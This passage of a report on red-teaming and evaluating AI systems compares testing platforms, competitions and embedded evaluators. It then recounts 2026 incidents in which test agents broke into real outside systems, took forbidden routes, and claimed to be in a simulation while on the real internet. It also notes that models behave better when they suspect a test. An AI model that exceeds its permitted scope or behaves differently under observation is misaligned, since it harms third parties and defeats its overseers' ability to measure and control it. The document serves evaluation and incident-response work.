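Tests also have to suit the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarise medical records, and that a mistake in a medical summary could do much more harm. They also advise against testing a small model with attacks written in a code it can't read, which would waste time and make the model look safer than it is.

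Microsoft chose these cases from its own work, so they show that custom testing can find such failures but not how often it does. They also don't show that an imaginative platform user would have missed them. Still, the argument is hard to dispute, because somebody has to think of an attack before it can be added to a shared library.

Some platforms can be tailored to a product. In 2024, Giskard could already write attacks from a short description of the application. Brokman and colleagues recommended customisable tools for firms with a single product, and a large ready-made collection of attacks, such as garak's, for companies with many different uses. NIST is taking a similar approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft, AI 200-2, that helps organisations assemble their own evaluations from separate tests and tools.

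The broadband company might use a ready-made set of jailbreaks, but its testers have to write their own attack on its ticket search tool, because nobody else's library would contain one.

### How public tests go stale

A public test becomes less useful when developers train their models on it, even if nobody is trying to cheat. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the test. If every leading model learns it, the test also becomes saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between them.

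The attacks from the public prompt injection competition may be an example. They now rarely work on recent Gemini models, but Google DeepMind's newer attacks can still break those models. The new attacker was also much stronger and had many more tries, so this doesn't prove that Google tuned its models to the old attacks.

A better check would use two sets of attacks written by the same people in the same way, one public and one secret. If a model fails 1 per cent of the public attacks and 12 per cent of the secret ones, it has probably learned the public set. AILuminate's hidden prompts make such a comparison possible.

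NIST (2026) has launched a programme in which developers volunteer their models and NIST runs them on hidden data in its own isolated environment. This keeps the data more secret than testing a closed model over the internet, which sends the prompts to the developer's computers. However, outsiders can't check secret tests for bad questions or wrong answers. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing old items when they replace them.

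### Shared blind spots and who owns the tools

If hundreds of firms rely on the same tool, an attack it doesn't test for may work against all of them. In Brokman and colleagues' comparison, only PyRIT's tests included conversations designed to break down a model's safeguards over several turns, and only garak and CyberSecEval tested for harmful code. A firm using just one of these tools would have missed something that another checked. Most of today's platforms also miss leaks of training data.

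When the maintainers of a shared tool add a new attack, every firm that installs the update can test for it, whereas an attack discovered by a consultant may stay in one client's report. Relying on a shared tool is most dangerous when firms treat a clean scan as proof of safety and do no other testing.

The ownership of shared testing tools adds a conflict of interest. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a widely used tool that people also use to test its competitors' models. Even without rigging results, OpenAI's engineers could add tests for rivals' weaknesses sooner than tests for their own, or stop supporting a feature that mostly benefits competitors' customers. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which own PyRIT and garak, also have commercial interests in AI.

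Promptfoo's code is open, so outsiders can inspect it and keep using an older version. But somebody has to do that work, and an old version will miss new attacks. A firm that uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's should repeat the most important tests with a tool from a different owner, then read the disputed answers. One-off evaluations don't avoid conflicts of interest either, since the developer often pays for them and decides what the testers may see.

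### Competitions and outside testers

A public competition combines some strengths of both approaches. The organisers give everyone the same models and scenarios, and the participants invent the attacks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prompt injection contest in October with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week, which helps keep a test from becoming outdated.

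The public contests use only models with safeguards, so they can't measure what a model could do without those safeguards. Gray Swan sometimes tests unprotected models in private contests, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best attacker on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and if such people drop out, competitions will lose some of the variety that makes them useful.

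Public bodies have run competitions too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot with NIST open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make mistakes and a film guide to reveal spoilers. Organisers then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software submitted by four companies. Another exercise, with Singapore's IMDA, covered nine countries and produced data for new benchmarks. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events can help smaller firms that couldn't afford a red team. Some of them helped organise the events, and they don't compare the results with what a professional team would have found.

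Microsoft's alliance of outside testers, announced in July 2026, puts more weight on independent research. Microsoft says its gifts to university laboratories carry no requirement to produce anything for its products, so the researchers can study problems that Microsoft would not have chosen. But the gifts may be small. Pistorius (2026) reported that the University of Washington received $25,000, which would pay for a few months of a researcher's time at most. The specialists Microsoft recruits for its own red team operations may learn more about its products but will have less freedom to choose what to study.

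Two developers have gone further by giving outside evaluators ongoing access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

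The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Standing access lets evaluators follow a model through development, which neither a scan nor a two-week visit allows. They could notice a worrying result that staff had explained away, or check whether the company ran the tests it promised. But readers can't easily compare the evaluators' reports if the evaluators had access to different information or if a redaction removed the number of attempts. METR works with both companies, so it could help by publishing the same basic facts about each of its assessments. The companies could also end these arrangements, unless a contract or law prevents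 them.

### Which to choose

A buyer comparing several models should start with a platform and run the same current tests on each one. A platform is also better for regression tests after an update, because repeating old attacks by hand is slow and people make mistakes. A firm launching an unusual product, or giving an agent a powerful new tool, needs people to attack that particular system. Uplift studies and tests for dangerous abilities need specialists, often with access to a version of the model without safeguards. When the public needs to know whether a developer's claims are true, the evaluators' right to publish matters more than which software they use.

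The broadband company could split its budget between a platform that runs every night and two outside testers who attack the assistant for a week before launch. It would add any new attacks they find to the nightly tests. A firm that can afford only one should probably start with a few days of custom testing if its assistant can reach customers' records or money, because a generic scan may never test those connections. For a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, the scan may be enough.

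A fair experiment could show whether this advice is right. Researchers would collect a varied set of real applications and plant realistic faults in them. One team would test each application with a shared platform, and another would test it with its own methods. Both teams would get the same time, money and access, and neither would see the other's results. Judges who didn't know which team wrote each report would confirm the faults and rate their severity.

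If custom testers found 60 per cent of the planted faults and platform users found 40 per cent, the experiment would need roughly 94 planted faults per approach to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if faults in the same application tended to be found or missed together. Planted faults would favour whichever approach the designers had in mind, so the judges should count faults that nobody planted.

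The researchers should then update the applications and repeat the tests, since a platform's main advantage may appear only in the second or third round. Another group could split the same budget between the two approaches. That group's result would be the most useful to a firm like the broadband company, which has to decide how many days of human testing to give up for a better nightly scan.

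## What can go wrong with the tests themselves?

Any test, whether it runs on a platform or is custom-made, can give a misleading result or do harm. The two dangers are connected because testers learn more about what a model can do when they give it better tools and fewer restrictions, but in 2026 some models with that freedom attacked real organisations.

### Tests that are too weak

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A poor set-up makes the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated network but gives it no way to run commands. The model fails, and the tester reports that it can't hack, even though a criminal would give it the missing tool.

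The easiest remedy is to allow more attempts. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step cyber range in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who tried once would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and one who tried three times would still have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing only failures.

Better tools can also change the result. A search tool, for example, could supply knowledge that a developer had filtered out of the training data. Expert help matters because a specialist who reads the transcripts may see why a model is failing. The model may have found the flaw, for instance, but given its answer in the wrong format.

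Sometimes the task itself is broken. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. A failure under those conditions reveals little about the agent's ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they run it, partly because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for forbidden ways to finish it.

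Testers can't prove that nobody will get more out of a model than they did, but they can report the number of attempts, the tools they used and the hours of expert work. If the score was still rising when they stopped, readers should treat it as a minimum.

A test set-up can also make a model look worse than the product customers use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside the exercise. When the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of the rate with the simpler set-up used for research models. The simpler set-up is still the right one for measuring what someone who stole the model's weights could do.

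### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often identify tasks as possible tests. A good result may then show only how a model behaves when it does so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it classes as real and 1 per cent of those it classes as tests. If it correctly classes nine in ten test tasks, the testers will measure a rate of 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the rate in real use.

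A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, doing things in a simulation that it would refuse to do to real people. After its models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In these simulations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 roughly 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 per cent implies for the real world.

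Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt that the newer models would stop if the targets were real. It also said that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first largely accepted the model's stated belief, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

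Testers can make their tasks more like ordinary use and compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. Counting only the runs in which a model's output doesn't mention a possible test is less reliable, because models don't always write out their reasoning.

### What a pass means

Passing a test means only that the model resisted the attacks in that test, in the version and set-up the testers used. Even that assumes the scoring was right and the model hadn't already learned the test.

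Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that its models might behave as badly as they did in the incidents. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps in its tests remain.

Its search for past incidents had a similar gap. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a batch of 300 such runs would have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of including at least one run involved in an incident.

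The broadband company should word its own results with the same care. Its testers can defend the statement "None of these 300 attempts, using these four kinds of attack, worked on version 12", but "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" would overstate their results.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All three had switched off some safeguards, as is normal in capability tests. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, Anthropic hadn't realised that its agents had it, and OpenAI had tried to prevent it.

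| Who disclosed it | Who was affected | What the organisation changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026), 21 July | Hugging Face, and the holders of four accounts on other services | Tighter isolation, wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and clearer rules on who can stop a test |
| Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 30 July | Three organisations, and others in the fourth incident | A pause in testing, live monitoring that can block an action, and conditions for outside testers |
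| AISI, 4 August | People who maintain a public software project, and other users of the code-sharing site GitHub | Internet access only where staff can justify it, live monitoring, and checks that tasks work as intended |

The harm varied. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. In the case Anthropic initially described as its most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases alert people, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

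The organisations also varied widely in how quickly they noticed. AISI's security staff spotted unusual traffic within about three days of the first known action, and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January but wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic could quickly reach two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything.

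OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also tests the alignment of models it uses only internally, which matters because a research model never intended for release was responsible for much of the attack.

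Outside researchers disagreed about what the AISI case meant. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of machines "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes the models' behaviour more seriously, because agents from several developers chose routes that nobody had authorised, even though the developers had strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

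AISI's figures give both of them some support. All seven models ran under the same permissive conditions, but the agents went beyond the test in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent) and none of the other five models' 44 runs, so the conditions can't be the whole explanation. But the weaker models may have stayed within the test only because they weren't capable of going beyond it, and the runs weren't fully independent, since some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind.

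Most of the known details come from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have engaged METR to investigate, and AISI said it intended to do the same. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. But Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and a government institute published its own mistakes, which are both hard to reconcile with a stunt.

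### The October 2026 guidance

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). CAISI wrote NIST's part. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

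NSA (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. Examples include moving sensitive data to the wrong place or breaking into a system. It also covers near misses.

Before anything goes wrong, an organisation should decide what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity, then run drills that cover everything from detection to reporting. It should also work with independent auditors and evaluators, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems. Hugging Face's experience shows why this is useful: the victim may know about an attack before the tester does.

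After an incident, the organisation should collect, keep and analyse the evidence, stop the activity, and check its controls before resuming testing. The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. These can conflict. For example, Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript but initially withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

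Under the guidance's definition, an agent that an attacker hijacks through prompt injection counts as acting on instructions, so the hijacking isn't primarily a control incident. The owner of a damaged computer would suffer just as much in either case, so a firm needs a plan for both hijackings and control incidents.

Some later steps also need more work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

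The broadband company can run a small drill in an afternoon. A manager announces that the test assistant has emailed 40 real customers and that each email contained another customer's address. The team has to stop the test, save the logs, identify everyone affected and draft the notices. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach like this to the regulator, so it helps to know beforehand who will decide whether to report it. To prevent a real breach, the test copy shouldn't be able to email real customers.

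### Sensitive records and the people who read them

Real personal data makes a test more realistic, but every copy is another place from which the data can leak. Testers usually reduce this risk by inventing people whose records resemble the real ones. Invented records don't suit every test. For instance, a membership inference test on an existing model may need records that were in its training data. Testers should then use as few real records as possible, limit who can see them and set a date for deleting them. Extraction tests can also produce a real person's phone number even if the test set didn't include one. The tester can record the match without copying the number into the report.

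When a misuse test gets past a model's safeguards, the testers are left with a dangerous answer that should have been blocked. They normally keep such answers in a separate, encrypted store that few people can open. The report that goes to a wider audience can give the type and severity of the failure without quoting the answer. The testers delete the answers once nobody needs them for a retest or an investigation.

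Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it increased its spending on security.

Testing can also be hard on the testers. Someone who checks whether a chatbot encourages suicide or describes child abuse may read such material all day, and may have to write it too, while playing an abuser or a person in despair. Managers can warn testers what a task involves, let them refuse it without penalty, limit their hours on the worst material and offer counselling. Software can blur images, or sort the answers first so that people see fewer of them. These measures also protect the results, because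 an exhausted tester is more likely to misjudge an answer. Contractors and volunteers need the same support as permanent staff, but a company can more easily overlook them.
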